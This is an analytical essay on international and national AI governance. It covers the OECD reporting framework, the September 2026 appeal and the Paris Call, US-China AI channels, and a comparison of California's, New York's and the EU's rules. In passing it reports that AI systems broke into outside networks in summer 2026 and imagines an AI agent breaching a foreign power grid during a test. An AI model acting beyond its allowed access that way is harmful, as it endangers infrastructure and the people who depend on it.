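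### A questionnaire that nobody checks

The G7 countries published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Its 11 actions include testing models, reporting on their limits and securing their weights. The G7 called the talks that produced the code the Hiroshima process, after the site of that year's summit.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Any organization can fill in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, manages them, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also firms that build no frontier models.

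The OECD does not verify the answers. If a company writes that it tests every major model before release, nobody checks this against its records, whereas visiting experts would in a Financial Action Task Force review. Companies also face no penalty for not participating. The framework puts participating companies' answers to the same questions in one place, which should help outsiders spot what a company has left out. But these reports, like the audits of the White House commitments, rely on what companies choose to disclose.

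### From mandatory testing to testing "where appropriate"

On September 21, 2026, after AI systems broke into outside networks that summer, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign it. The signatories called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation," with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a dangerous threshold.

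Seven weeks later, on November 9, French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. This time companies signed as well. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

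Five of the six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September appeal, so the two texts make a useful comparison.

| Subject | September appeal, signed by political leaders | Paris Call, signed by companies too |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release, with sufficient access | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
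| Serious incidents | Governments to strengthen shared reporting | Signatories see value in stronger reporting, and in exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| International body | Explore an institution that can enable verification | Build on the existing network of institutes |
| Shutting down models | Not mentioned | Developers commit to mechanisms for this, including during training |

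The terms on testing became much weaker once developers had to accept them. Developers also added that outside evaluation should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements," so a company that changes nothing can claim to comply. However, demanding mandatory testing of others is easier than promising it oneself, and the September signatories had bound no company. The promise of shutdown mechanisms is new and fairly specific, though it does not settle when to use them.

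The Paris signatories also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities establish or recognize. How much this requires of a country depends on whether it has such standards. The signatories agreed to publish the nonsensitive results of their evaluations in a common format, which outsiders could check, but they set no deadline. Stanciuc reports that there are also no shared risk limits and that the French group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

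Even the list of signatories is unsettled. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits it. These differences are harmless while nothing depends on the text, but they would matter a great deal if someone wanted to hold a signatory to it.

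### What Washington and Beijing put in writing

The United States and China, the two countries missing from both texts, dealt with each other directly. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American account and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

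These undertakings do not restrict what either country builds, but they could still be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity network during a test. Beijing has to decide quickly whether this is an attack, and a call from Washington explaining the accident could prevent retaliation that neither side wants. But Washington would have reason to call it an accident even if it were an attack, which is the problem Crawford and Sobel described. The channel will therefore work better if the two sides have already used it for minor incidents and found each other truthful.

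The leaders' public statements are a poorer guide. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, observed that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails just after American and Chinese officials had held their first AI dialogue. In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump again rejected global regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

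The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An officer who approves a list of targets each morning is arguably "involved" in every strike that follows. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had put a narrower point in writing, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That is much clearer and probably easier to accept, since neither government is likely to want a machine to make that decision.

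### What the laws took from company frameworks

Williams and Freund note that companies' voluntary safety frameworks have served as a foundation for three sets of rules: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A code of practice details what the EU act requires for the most capable models, and companies can follow it to show compliance. Signing the code is optional, and Meta refused, but the act's duties apply to every company that sells such models in the EU, whether or not it has signed the code.

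| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines possible from August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and comply with it | Publish it and comply with it | Submit it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary where needed |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
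| Outside evaluation | Describe any use of it | Describe any use of it | Required, with exceptions |
| Duty to hold back a model | None | None | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws require a large developer to have a framework but leave its contents largely to the company. Under SB 53, a large developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can therefore legally weaken a safeguard, as long as it does so openly. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

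Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the statutes, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company can then promise more in the voluntary policy than the law requires, without a regulator enforcing the additional promises, and can withdraw them later. This is sensible legal practice, but it means that passing a law about frameworks does not automatically make a company's most ambitious promises enforceable.

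Some AI safety measures that look voluntary now overlap with legal requirements. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports when it gave up its promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, the contents of these reports broadly match those of the quarterly risk reports required by California's SB 53 and the safety reports under the European code. The public does gain something, because Anthropic publishes its reports, whereas the California reports go to a state office. But the company would have had to do much of the underlying work anyway.

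The European code comes closest to turning into law the hardest promise made in Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own test of what is acceptable, but the AI Office can question that test and the evidence behind it. European fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the American laws will have to rely more on publicity and the fear of stricter rules.

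### What federal preemption would undo

An act of Congress can override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order leaves SB 53 and the RAISE Act in place unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

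If that happened without a federal substitute, companies would no longer have to publish frameworks or report incidents to the states, and employees who warn of catastrophic risks would lose the protection of SB 53. Companies that sell in Europe would still have to assess their models for the AI Office, but much of what they give the office is confidential, so the American public would know less even if the companies' conduct hardly changed. The White House Accord has no penalties and would not replace the state duties.

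### Did the promises prepare these laws or delay stronger ones?

Voluntary frameworks made the laws easier to write. Legislators could see what a framework contained, and companies that already had one could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The largest companies are also less likely to fight a law that requires what they already do, though such a law changes their behavior less.

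The claim that promises delayed stronger laws rests partly on SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months after the Seoul pledges. The timing is consistent with the claim, but Newsom did not argue that the companies' promises were enough. The reason he gave was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

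Europe provides clearer evidence of an attempt to delay regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The AI Act nonetheless imposed binding duties the next year. Company commitments also did not stop Biden from regulating in the United States, where he introduced a reporting requirement only three months after the first commitments were made.

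New York's experience suggests that companies' voluntary promises can also weaken legislation indirectly. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amended version dropped the prohibition. By then SB 53, which was modeled on what companies were willing to publish, had become the standard that other states could match without seeming hostile to the industry. Lobbying and the threat of federal preemption may explain the change better than the companies' promises do, but those promises had provided the basis for the weaker alternative.

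The claim that voluntary commitments delay regulation is more plausible at the federal level in 2026, where President Trump praises companies for policing themselves while opposing legislation. But he had opposed AI regulation long before the companies signed the accord, which gave him a better argument for his position.
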